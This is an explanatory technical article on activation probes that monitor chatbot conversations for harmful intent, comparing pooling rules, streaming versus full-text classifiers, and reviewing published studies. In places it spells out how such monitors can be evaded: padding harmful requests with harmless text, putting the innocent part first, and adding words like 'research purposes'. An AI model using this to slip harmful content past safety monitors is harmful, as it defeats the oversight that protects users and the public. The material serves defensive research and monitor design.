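# Activation probes that detect harmful intent in conversations token by token, compared with classifiers that read the whole exchange

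## What an activation probe is and what it is compared with

An activation probe is a small classifier that scores some property of a text, using the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. Developers can use probes to monitor conversations with a chat model for misuse, such as requests for help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. They train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around the training), so developers add a separate monitor.

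The obvious way to monitor a conversation is to have a second language model read it. That can work well, but it takes a lot of computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, to screen the traffic of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds roughly 25% to the computation. A probe avoids nearly all of that extra computation because it reuses what the monitored model has already computed to produce its reply. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google DeepMind runs probes on its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks. It remains uncertain how much accuracy is lost by using a probe instead of a second model, and how early in a conversation a probe can detect harmful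 intent.

### From text to a token score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rare word or a punctuation mark. The tokens pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has its own vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, called its activation at that layer. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result back to them. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. Probes usually read the residual stream, though some read the output of one part of a layer before it is added.

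In a chat model, the activation for each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. A probe's output at that token is therefore based only on the conversation so far, and is available as soon as the model has processed the token.

The simplest probe is linear:

z_t = w · x_t + b

Here x_t is the activation for token t, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. The result, z_t, is the token score, also called a logit. A sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, while 2 becomes about 0.88 and −3 about 0.05.

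To train the probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, collect the activations, and adjust w and b so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If p is the probability of harm that the probe assigns to an example, the penalty is −log p when the example is harmful and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless. Training changes only the probe, not the model. On a single layer, this is ordinary logistic regression, and *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) treats it as the baseline for all activation monitoring. The method goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached such classifiers to image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers.

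In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. They calculate that a separate language model with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Some newer probes replace the single weighted sum with a small neural network, but they are still tiny compared with any language model.

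The direction w is whatever separates the probe's training examples, and the evidence is against treating it as the model's own concept of harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted directions on just 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and separated the two kinds very well across 12 small models. But when he fitted one direction to the largest activation values over all the prompt's tokens and another to the values at the last token only, the two lay about 73 degrees apart, and both still worked. He also had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt to keep the probe from learning it, because nearly all the harmful prompts in his source data ended in a full stop and most of the harmless ones did not.

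In the same experiments, Llorente-Saguer also tested models that others had modified to remove the tendency to refuse. The main measure of detection accuracy changed by no more than 0.003. A model's activations can apparently indicate that a request is harmful even when the model complies, and a probe is useful in that situation.

### Labels for whole exchanges, verdicts on prefixes

Training requires labels, and in most of this work each label covers a whole exchange (the user's messages and the model's replies). The labeler, usually another language model, marks the exchange as harmful or harmless but doesn't mark where the harm occurs. Cunningham and colleagues call these exchange-level labels.

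A deployed monitor has to judge a prefix, the part of the exchange seen so far, because the reply goes out to the user token by token. "Streaming" here means giving a usable verdict on each prefix. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* as a mismatch between training and use.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* argues that giving every token the label of its whole exchange harms the probe's training. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless questions about fermentation tanks, then one asks how to grow a pathogen and the other how to brew beer. The probe receives identical activations for the shared opening, labelled "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. If it assigns probability p to "harmful", its average penalty on the opening is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.5.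 Training therefore pushes the probe towards rating innocent text as 50% likely to be harmful.

Training only on the last token, where the label at least applies to everything before it, causes a different problem. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Kelp*, a paper on a streaming monitor from Alibaba, that this teaches the monitor to be right at the end and encourages late alarms.

Finer labels are the direct remedy, and they show how coarse the usual labels are. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, built a dataset of 29,000 prompts and replies with a label on each sentence and word. In harmful replies to harmful prompts, only 46% of the sentences were harmful. The word labels are cruder, because a simple rule marks every noun, verb and adjective in a harmful sentence as harmful. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time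 Detection of Cyber Misuse*, used a language model to split each conversation into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and to judge each chunk in light of the preceding text. They left a chunk unlabelled when the judging model could not settle on an answer.

### Harmful requests, harmful help and alarming topics

A single label per exchange also doesn't distinguish a harmful request, in which the user seeks something dangerous, from a harmful reply, which provides something dangerous. An exchange often contains one without the other. The dataset of Li, Sheng and colleagues has 12,677 harmful prompts with harmful replies, 6,091 harmful prompts with harmless replies, and only 160 harmless prompts with harmful replies. These proportions reflect how they assembled the data, which included replies from a model without safety training, so they are weak evidence of how common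 each combination is in real traffic.

When a user asks for malware and the model refuses, Alfano and colleagues want the monitor's score to rise at the request, fall during the refusal, and rise again if the model later complies. That seems right for a system that has to decide whether to cut off a reply. But a probe that flags every exchange containing a harmful request can score very well under exchange-level labels, and the test would not show whether it can tell a refusal from a harmful answer. Other monitors classify only the request, as Kramár and colleagues do with what users send to Gemini, so their results don't depend on whether the model went on to help.

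Some harmless topics also sound dangerous. A toxicologist and a poisoner use many of the same words. The overlap is worse in computer security, where a request to attack a system can look almost identical to a request to test its defences. When Alfano and colleagues generate test scenarios, they therefore separate techniques that are always harmless, such as writing a security patch, from those that are always harmful, such as releasing a worm, and those that depend on the purpose, such as scanning a network. A monitor that reacts to vocabulary will flag most attackers, but also a great many professionals.

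### Two comparisons that are often run together

"Probe against classifier" can refer to two separate contrasts.

One difference between monitors is whether they read the activations of the model being monitored or the text. Monitors that read text come in two main forms. A prompted classifier is a general-purpose language model that receives the conversation along with instructions to judge it. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled examples to do this one job. According to Tillman and Mossing, prompting can work without labelled examples but needs extra computation for every conversation, while a probe adds almost no computation but may need a lot of labelled data first.

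The other contrast is timing. A classifier can stream, judging the exchange so far as it unfolds, or judge it once it is finished. This contrast is independent of the first, because text classifiers can stream too. The exchange classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is a language model that checks the reply in batches of tokens as it appears. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Qwen team, describes two versions of a text-reading guard model, one that judges completed text and one that judges token by token. Li, Sheng and colleagues report that their streaming text monitor, after reading on average the first 18% of a reply, matched classifiers that see all of it. Many probes do not stream, at least as their designers train and test them. Those in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), give one score to a finished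 text.

| | Verdict on a prefix | Verdict on the finished text |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes in activations** | probes of Cunningham and colleagues (2026) and Alfano and colleagues; Kelp | probes of McKenzie and colleagues |
| **Takes in text** | streaming version of Qwen3Guard; exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | other version of Qwen3Guard; fine-tuned classifiers of He and colleagues |

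An experiment that compares the top left of this table with the bottom right changes two things at once. If the streaming probe performs worse, the reason may be that activations carry less usable information than text, or that the probe had access to less of the conversation.

Timing matters less for prompts, because a prompt is complete before the reply begins and a monitor can read all of it and still act in time. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) notes that the difficulty lies with replies, and presents a text monitor that tries to forecast where a partial reply is heading. If a classifier needs the whole reply, the developer must either hold the reply back until the check is done or let the user read it first.

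### Why the false-positive rate decides so much

A monitor produces a score, whatever its input, and the developer picks a threshold above which the system acts. The true-positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both rates.

When harmful exchanges are rare, reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of a monitor's flags much more than catching more of the harm. Suppose a service handles one million exchanges, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall at a 1% FPR. The monitor catches 90 harmful exchanges but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its flags are correct. Perfect recall would raise that share to about 1%. With recall still at 90%, cutting the FPR to 0.1% would raise it to about 8%, and cutting the FPR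 to 0.01% would raise it to about 47%.

Streaming makes this harder, because a monitor that can stop a reply at any token can be wrong at every token. The chemical and biological exchanges that He and colleagues use average about 3,000 tokens. If errors at each token were independent, keeping false alarms to 1% of exchanges would allow about one false alarm in 300,000 tokens. Neighbouring token scores are far from independent, so the real requirement is looser. This requirement is still why nobody acts on the first token score above zero.

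Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) gives an equivalent definition, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

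AUROC gives every part of the FPR axis the same weight, so it barely reflects performance below 1% FPR, where a usable monitor has to operate. That range is one hundredth of the axis, so a monitor could miss everything there and lose at most 0.01 of its AUROC. Llorente-Saguer found that a deployed safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of the harmful prompts at a 1% FPR.

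Many papers therefore report TPR at 1% FPR, which is easy to understand but noisy because it depends on a handful of borderline harmless cases. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues prefer log-space AUROC. They plot FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%, so that the stretch from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the stretch from 1% to 10%. If the area is scaled so that a perfect monitor gets 1, the measure is the average TPR across that range. Random guessing then gets about 0.02 instead of 0.5, so a log-space AUROC of 0.7 is a much better result than an ordinary AUROC of 0.7.

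These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which harmless cases were in the test. In their probe experiments, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set thresholds so that the monitor flags 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Alfano and colleagues allow the monitor to flag 5% of harmless conversations, but they chose those conversations to be difficult, so neither rate can be converted into the other.

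Developers can also tolerate more false alarms if a false alarm does not block anybody. In a cascade, a cheap classifier, such as a probe, screens everything and passes some cases to an expensive one for the decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost as that of the first stage plus that of the second multiplied by the share of harmless traffic passed on. In their illustrative figures, a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model and a large classifier adds 25%. If the probe passes on 5% of that traffic, the pair adds 0.1 + 0.05 × 25, or 1.35%. The second stage can clear most of the false alarms, but it never receives a harmful exchange that the probe let through, so an attacker who can reliably fool the probe does not have to fool the better classifier.

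## Pooling rules applied to two short conversations

A probe gives every token its own score, but a monitor has to judge a conversation, so something has to combine the scores. The formula that does this is a pooling rule, which some papers call aggregation. Two invented exchanges of eight tokens each are enough to show how much depends on it:

Exchange A: −3, −3, 5, −3, −3, −3, −3, −3

Exchange B: −3, −3, −3, −3, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5

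Positive scores suggest harm and negative scores suggest harmlessness. Conversation A is harmless but contains one alarming word, perhaps in a question about a video game in which the player spreads a plague. Conversation B starts harmlessly and turns harmful halfway through. It has four moderately suspicious tokens in a row, but none of its tokens scores nearly as high as the alarming word in A. The monitor raises an alarm when the pooled score is above 0. It should flag B but not A.

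In the formulas below, T is the number of tokens, z_t is the score of token t, and S is the pooled score.

### Seven ways to combine the same scores

Last-token pooling ignores everything except the final score:

S = z_T

Using only the last token's score gives −3 for A and 1.5 for B. Both verdicts are correct, but B's is correct only because the conversation stops in the middle of its harmful part. One more harmless token would take B to −3 as well. The model has read the whole text by the last token, so the activation there could in principle summarize it, but McKenzie and colleagues found that this rule performed consistently poorly. To try to fix this, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues added a question to the end of the input, asking whether the text contained harmful biological information, and read the score at the question's last token. The question can lead the model to gather the evidence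 in one place, but the model also has to process the extra tokens.

Mean pooling gives every token an equal say:

S = (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_T) / T

The mean score is −16/8, or −2, for A and −6/8, or −0.75, for B. The alarming word in A doesn't change the verdict, but the mean misses B because its four harmless tokens score twice as far below zero as its harmful tokens score above it. If B continued with harmful tokens at the same score, the mean would turn positive only at the ninth harmful token.

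Mean pooling simplifies training because a linear probe's average score over a text equals its score on the text's average activation. Researchers can therefore average the activations from thousands of tokens into a single vector and train on that. The trained weights can still score each token separately, so the probe can use a different pooling rule later.

Maximum pooling goes to the other extreme and takes the highest token score:

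S = max(z_1, …, z_T)

B now gets 1.5, a correct alarm. A gets 5, a false alarm and a much louder one.

Softmax pooling is a weighted average in which a token's weight grows exponentially with its own score:

S = Σ w_t z_t, where w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

The temperature τ controls how uneven the weights are. He et al. use τ = 1. In A, the alarming word has a relative weight of e^5, about 148, against 0.05 for each of the other tokens. It therefore gets 99.8% of the total weight, and S is 4.98. For B, S is 1.45. At this temperature, softmax pooling gives nearly the same result as taking the maximum.

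A higher temperature moves the result towards the mean. McKenzie and colleagues use τ = 5, which would give 0.31 for A and 0.20 for B, so A would still be a false alarm, but a marginal one. At τ = 6 the scores would be −0.19 and 0.06, and both conversations would be classified correctly, but a single extra harmless token would push B below zero.

Attention pooling also takes a weighted average, but the weights come from a second set of trained numbers, q:

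S = Σ w_t z_t, where w_t = e^(a_t) / Σ_j e^(a_j) and a_t = q · x_t

The attention score a_t determines how much a token counts, while z_t still measures how harmful it looks, so a token can look harmful but count for little. Larger versions train several such pairs, called heads, and add up their outputs.

The attention scores for the two examples are also invented. They are 3 on the last two tokens of A and the last four of B, and 0 everywhere else. A token with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with 0. A then gets −2.83 and B gets 1.29, so both verdicts are right. But these verdicts depend entirely on the choice of attention scores. If A's alarming word had a score of 3 and its other tokens had 0, A would get 2.93, another false alarm.

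McKenzie and colleagues illustrate both patterns with prompts to a real probe. In one, about laundering money, "money" and "launder" have the highest scores of both kinds, and the probe rates the prompt as high-stakes. In the other, "jammer" looks the most worrying, but the attention scores are highest on "research" and "purposes", so the probe rates the prompt as low-stakes. That rating is useful if the research is real, but presumably someone could also get it by merely typing those words.

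The maximum of rolling means averages the scores over a window of M consecutive tokens, slides the window along the text, and takes the highest average:

S = max over t of (z_(t−M+1) + … + z_t) / M

With M = 4, the highest-scoring windows in A contain the 5 and three scores of −3, which average −1. The last window in B averages 1.5. The rule therefore correctly flags B and not A, without using attention scores. The single word in A would raise an alarm by itself only if it scored above 9.

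A window of 4 suits B well because B has exactly four harmful tokens. With harmless tokens at −3 and harmful ones at 1.5, harmful text has to fill more than two thirds of a window to bring its average above zero. Actual windows are longer. Kramár and colleagues use 10 tokens by default, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues 16, and McKenzie and colleagues 40. At those lengths, plain averaging would need at least 7, 11 and 27 harmful tokens in one window, so it would miss a very short harmful passage. But with a window of 16, a lone word would need a score above 45 to set off an alarm.

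An exponential moving average (EMA) does something similar without a fixed window. It keeps one running value and moves it part of the way towards each new score:

E_t = α z_t + (1 − α) E_(t−1), with E_0 = 0, and S = max(E_1, …, E_T)

With a weight α of 0.5, the running value in A falls to −1.5 and then −2.25, rises to 1.38 at the alarming word, and drops to −0.81 at the next token. In B it is −2.81 after the harmless half, then rises through −0.66, 0.42 and 0.96 to 1.23. So this rule catches B but also flags A.

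| Pooling rule | A (harmless) | B (harmful) | Result at threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −2 | −0.75 | misses B |
| Maximum | 5 | 1.5 | false alarm on A |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 4.98 | 1.45 | false alarm on A |
| Attention | −2.83 | 1.29 | both right |
| Maximum of rolling means, window 4 | −1 | 1.5 | both right |
| Largest EMA, weight 0.5 | 1.38 | 1.23 | false alarm on A |

A pooling rule that misclassifies a conversation at a threshold of 0 may still work if developers move the threshold. The mean scores B, the harmful conversation, above A, the harmless one, so any threshold between −2 and −0.75 would separate them. The maximum, softmax at temperature 1 and the EMA at weight 0.5 all score A above B, so any threshold low enough to catch B also flags A.

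These examples are limited because they hold the token scores fixed, whereas a pooling rule used in training also shapes the scores. With the maximum, each training text adjusts the probe only through its highest-scoring token, while the mean spreads the adjustment over all the tokens. A probe trained with the maximum might have learned to give A's alarming word a score below 5. Several newer designs are meant to fall between the maximum and the mean. He and colleagues, for example, average the K highest windows instead of taking only the highest.

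### Two settings that change what an EMA detects

The false alarm on A depends heavily on the EMA's setup, which differs between papers that use the same name for the method.

He et al. use a weight of 0.1, so each token moves the running value much less. A then peaks at −0.01 and doesn't trigger the alarm. B reaches only −0.16 by its eighth token and doesn't trigger it either, although one more harmful token would take it above zero. This lag is a serious problem in an eight-token conversation but would be a minor delay in an exchange of 3,000 tokens. When He et al. raised the weight from 0.1 to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, detection got worse with each increase.

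An EMA with a weight of 0.1 also behaves much like a 16-token window. If the running value has settled at −3, both need 11 harmful tokens scoring 1.5 to lift it above zero. This helps explain a mismatch in the method of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, who train with a 16-token window but use an EMA once the probe is deployed. They switch for convenience, since an EMA stores only one number between tokens, while a window stores the last 16 scores. They didn't try training with the EMA because the window already worked well and was easy to implement.

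The other setting is whether to average the raw scores or the probabilities. Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores, as in the calculation above. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, who introduced the EMA for probes, first convert every score to a probability with the sigmoid function. The score of the alarming word in A then becomes 0.993, −3 becomes 0.047, and 1.5 becomes 0.818. With a weight of 0.5, the largest EMA is 0.51 for A and 0.77 for B.

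That reverses the order of the two exchanges. A raw score can be arbitrarily high, but a probability can't exceed 1, so one token can add at most 0.5 to the running value. A threshold of 0.6 would flag B but not a single word surrounded by tokens like A's, however alarming the word. Averaging probabilities discards the difference between a strongly suspicious token and an overwhelmingly suspicious one, but that seems like a good trade for a monitor meant not to react to single words.

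### How much harmless text it takes to hide B

Suppose B continues with harmless tokens, each with a token score of −3 and an attention score of 0. The maximum and the maximum of rolling means both stay at 1.5, and the largest EMA stays at 1.23. The mean falls from −0.75 towards −3. The attention-pooled score falls below zero after 37 extra tokens, and the softmax-pooled score after 177.

The two numbers come from comparing the weights of harmful and harmless tokens. Under softmax, a harmful token in B weighs e^4.5, or 90 times as much as a harmless one. A harmless token's score is twice as far from zero, so each harmful token can cancel 45 harmless ones, and four can cancel 180. B already contains four harmless tokens, so it can take another 176 before the 177th moves its score to the harmless side of zero. Under attention pooling, a harmful token weighs 20 times as much as a harmless one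 and cancels 10. Four harmful tokens therefore cancel 40, which leaves room for 36 more harmless ones.

A longer harmful passage could be detected with more padding around it, so detection depends on the passage's share of the text. With these scores, mean pooling detects harmful tokens only when they make up more than two thirds of the text. Attention pooling needs about 9%, and softmax pooling about 2.2%. Kramár and colleagues test their probes on prompts of around 900,000 tokens, where a harmful request of 100 tokens would make up about 0.01%, far below even the softmax threshold.

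However, a false alarm lasts a long time under softmax. A's score falls below zero only after 4,962 harmless tokens, compared with 177 for B. A single very high score therefore lasts 28 times as long as a run of moderate ones, when a monitor that has to distinguish vocabulary from intent should let the run last longer.

Researchers have seen dilution in real probes. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a prompt that asks for a three-day Barcelona itinerary and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. They report that such harmless context can lower their attention probe's score. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues introduced the EMA because their mean-pooled probe did worse on long inputs, where dangerous content could be a tiny fraction of the text.

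In the best direct comparison, Kramár and colleagues trained linear probes with mean pooling, then pooled their scores in two ways. The probe missed 99% of the attacks placed inside very long prompts when it used the mean, but fewer than 2% when it used the largest exponential moving average (EMA). Using the largest EMA also raised the share of harmless long prompts it flagged from 0.5% to about 14%.

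Taking the maximum inherently makes false alarms more likely in longer texts, because the highest score in a harmless text tends to rise with the text's length. Kramár and colleagues had set the thresholds on short prompts, and a harmless text thousands of times longer may well exceed a threshold that almost no short text reaches by accident. Averaging over the whole text, by contrast, makes harm easier to hide as the text grows.

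### Later context cannot change an earlier token's score

Each activation depends only on the text so far, so the alarming word in exchange A keeps its score of 5 whatever comes next. If the user then explains that the plague is part of a game, the explanation can lower the scores of later tokens, which can in turn lower the pooled score under the mean, softmax or attention.

McKenzie and colleagues give an example of this problem. Someone wrote that they had gone through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery and wondered if this was wrong. Their probe rated the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers removed the word "emergency". The model computes its activation for "emergency" after reading about the food order, which might have helped, but before reading "exit doors". The words that make the phrase ordinary therefore cannot affect that activation.

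A full-sequence classifier, a language model that gives one verdict on a finished text, has an advantage here. It may also process the text from left to right, but it answers after the last word, so it can use both "emergency" and "exit doors". Last-token pooling can in principle use the same information, but a rule that adds up scores across tokens has to include those the probe produced before the sentence was complete.

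Once the model has processed a token, an attacker cannot lower that token's score by typing more text. Later text can outweigh the score under some pooling rules, but not under one that takes the maximum.

### Does a pooling rule need the whole exchange?

He and colleagues compare their method with five earlier probes. They state that only two of these, both of which use windows, can predict harmful intent without the full exchange. One, by Kramár and colleagues, takes an attention-weighted average within each window and then uses the highest average. The other is the windowed probe of Cunningham, Wei and colleagues. The remaining three, which use the mean, softmax and attention over all tokens, supposedly need the full exchange.

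A monitor can update mean, attention and softmax pooling after each token without going back to the earlier ones. For the mean, it stores a running total and a count. In attention pooling, the weights have to add up to 1, so each new token changes the weights of all the earlier ones, but it shrinks them all by the same factor. The monitor can therefore keep a running numerator, Σ e^(a_t) z_t, and a running denominator, Σ e^(a_t), add the new token's contribution to each, and divide. Softmax pooling works the same way, with z_t/τ in place of a_t.

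Kramár and colleagues derive an equivalent update for attention probes. If S_n is the pooled score after n tokens and D_n is the denominator, then:

D_(n+1) = D_n + e^(a_(n+1))

β = e^(a_(n+1)) / D_(n+1)

S_(n+1) = S_n + β (z_(n+1) − S_n)

In exchange B, the pooled score after four tokens is −3 and the denominator is 4. The fifth token has an attention score of 3, which adds about 20.1 to the denominator, so β is 20.1/24.1, or 0.83. The pooled score therefore moves 83% of the way from −3 to 1.5, which brings it to 0.75. The full formula gives the same result for the first five tokens.

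The total work grows only in proportion to the length of the text, and the monitor stores two numbers per head. Kramár and colleagues recommend storing the logarithm of the denominator, because the exponentials could otherwise become too large for the computer to represent. The shortcut requires a fixed q, which these probes have. It would fail for a probe with several layers of attention.

The update has the same form as an EMA, except that the weight β changes with each token. If all attention scores are equal, β is 1/n, so the thousandth token is diluted and moves the pooled score only a thousandth of the way toward its own score. An EMA with a weight of 0.5 moves halfway toward each new token's score, however much text came before.

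Alfano and colleagues trained an attention probe with running sums on their chunk labels and used it as one of their baselines. With thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless validation conversations, it detected 88% of the harmful chunks in their test, but it also flagged a larger share of the harmless chunks than any other monitor they compared.

### Alarms that can reverse and alarms that cannot

He and colleagues have a point, but only about what the score on a prefix means. A probe that pools over the whole text is trained on finished exchanges. Its training penalty depends on the final pooled score, so it isn't trained to give a sensible score halfway through. Researchers usually set its threshold on finished exchanges too.

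If the alarming word in exchange A comes first, the scores are 5 followed by seven values of −3. The final mean is still −2, but the running mean is 5 after the first token, 1 after the second, and below zero from the third onward. A monitor that checks only the final mean therefore raises no alarm, while one that applies the same threshold to every prefix raises a false alarm at the first token.

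Acting on every prefix means, in effect, pooling by the highest value that the running mean reaches. This can't be lower than the final mean and is often higher, so the false-positive rate measured on finished exchanges no longer applies. A developer could correct this by resetting the threshold using the highest prefix score in each harmless exchange. But the probe would still have been trained only on final scores, a problem that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues address by changing the training penalty.

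For a monitor that acts at the first alarm, the effect of dilution also depends on whether the harmless text comes before or after B. If it comes after, the running attention score is already above zero at the fifth token, and the monitor can stop the reply before any of the padding arrives. If the same 37 harmless tokens come before B, the attention score never rises above zero. An attacker facing a streaming monitor would therefore benefit from putting the harmless part first, as the Barcelona prompt does.

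Max pooling keeps the highest value so far, so the pooled score never falls and an alarm is never reversed. If the score passes the threshold at token 500, it will still be above the threshold at the end. A finished exchange therefore gets an alarm exactly when one of its prefixes did, and a false-positive rate measured on finished exchanges remains valid in streaming. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues build their monitor around the same logic, since a single flag blocks the rest of the exchange.

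He and colleagues are right about the two windowed probes, but the windows aren't what makes the alarms final. The plain maximum and the largest EMA have no window, and their alarms are just as final. McKenzie and colleagues used the maximum of rolling means to score finished texts, but the same rule could run on streaming text unchanged. The window makes the score less sensitive to single words but delays the alarm somewhat. In exchange B, the plain maximum raises the alarm at the first harmful token and the four-token window raises it at the third.

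| Pooling rule | What the monitor stores | First alarm in A | First alarm in B | Can later tokens reverse an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | total and count | none | none | yes |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | numerator and denominator | token 3 | token 5 | yes |
| Attention | numerator and denominator for each head | none | token 5 | yes |
| Maximum | highest score | token 3 | token 5 | no |
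| Maximum of rolling means, window 4 | last four scores and highest mean | none | token 7 | no |
| Largest EMA, weight 0.5 | current and highest value | token 3 | token 6 | no |

The first tokens of an exchange can't fill a window. In training, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues leave out the positions before the sixteenth token, unless the whole text is shorter than that. When Alfano and colleagues smooth scores with a window, they average whatever tokens are available. A monitor that does this can score very short prefixes, but a single word affects the average more when there are fewer tokens. If A's alarming word came first, the average over that one token would be 5.

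An alarm that stays on once triggered suits a system that ends the conversation at the first flag. Alfano and colleagues instead want a score that falls again during a refusal. This requires a monitor to use the current score, which can rise or fall, rather than the highest score so far.

No pooling rule can clear an exchange before it ends. B's first four tokens all score −3, the same as in an exchange that stays harmless, so any formula applied to those four scores must give both exchanges the same result. A low score on a prefix can only mean that nothing has gone wrong yet. In their speed tests, Alfano and colleagues therefore hold back each generated token until it has been scored, then release it without any guarantee about the next one.

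## Detecting high-stakes conversations with Llama 3.3 70B

McKenzie and colleagues built their probes to detect "high-stakes" conversations, a much broader category than harmful intent. A conversation is high-stakes if the model's output could have serious real-world consequences. This includes someone asking how to launder money, but also a patient asking about medication or a saver asking where to invest. Good results on this task therefore don't show that a probe can distinguish someone planning a poisoning from a parent worried about one, since both conversations may be high-stakes.

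The study is still a good starting point for comparing pooling rules because the team tried six of them on the same data. As far as they knew, nobody had used softmax pooling or the maximum of rolling means for activation probes before. They did the work at LASR Labs, an AI safety research programme, and released it in June 2025. They presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

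The main probes read the residual stream at layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, chosen by cross-validation (repeatedly training on part of the data and testing on the rest). Llama 3.3 70B is from 2024, as is GPT-4o, which wrote the training data and did all the labelling. The Gemma 3 models in the comparison are from 2025. The follow-up studies mostly probe models of the same generation, so they don't show how a probe on a current frontier model would compare with a current classifier.

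### Synthetic training texts and outside test sets

The training data consists of about 8,000 short texts. When the team asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, it relied too much on a few giveaway words, so they split the generation into steps. GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations involving similar people. In one pair, a teacher's class finds dead fish near a chemical plant, while another teacher's class loses interest in composting. GPT-4o then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send, in four languages and with varying tone, length and style.

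GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every text from 1 to 10, and the team dropped texts rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. Finally, they trained a classifier that uses only which words a text contains, and removed texts dominated by the most predictive words. For example, "crisis" and "emergency" predicted high stakes, while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes.

This filtering didn't remove every shortcut. The team found that phrases like "minor wound" could still mislead the probe when the situation was serious. But their attention probe must use more than vocabulary, because it did far better on outside texts than a classifier based on word statistics that they trained on the same data.

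They tested on six outside datasets, five of them with texts that people wrote:

| Test set | Contents | Test examples | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | chatbot conversations, including harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | prompts meant to draw out harmful answers | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE | synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
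| MT Samples | doctors' reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | social media posts | 540 | 170 |
| MTS Dialog | conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The synthetic training texts average only 99 tokens, so several of these test sets differ from them in length as well as subject. GPT-4o labelled the test sets too, and the team again dropped the ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples. Dropping the ambiguous cases makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than real traffic, where a monitor has to score them.

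To check the labels, the main contributors rated 20 examples from each set, with two people rating each example. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time. On Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural background, agreement fell to 75% and 58%, so a small difference between two monitors on that set is weak evidence that one is better. The team acknowledges that, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, the probes may have learned how GPT-4o in particular labels stakes.

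### Which pooling rules did best

Attention, softmax and mean pooling did best, with small gaps between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, which the team used to make design choices, and they used it for most of the remaining experiments. Softmax was slightly ahead on the test data. Last-token pooling was consistently poor. Taking the maximum or the maximum of rolling means worked nearly as well as the best three methods on MTS Dialog but was weaker overall.

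The team thinks the top three rules did best because they use every token's score, and whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole text. They suggest that a few specific words may determine the answer in MTS Dialog, which would favour taking the maximum score. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately, and MTS Dialog is by far the smallest set. It also doesn't fully account for why last-token pooling fails, because the model has read the whole text by the last token.

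Even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to harmful intent. A single request for a nerve agent makes a conversation harmful however much innocent text surrounds it, and averaging over the whole conversation works badly in such cases.

Later comparisons don't produce the same ranking. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested four of the six rules on replies from Qwen2.5 32B, this time to detect unsafe content. Mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.982, last-token pooling 0.972, the maximum of rolling means 0.971 and attention 0.965. Differences in training could account for gaps this small, but the results don't support assuming that attention works best or that last-token pooling doesn't work.

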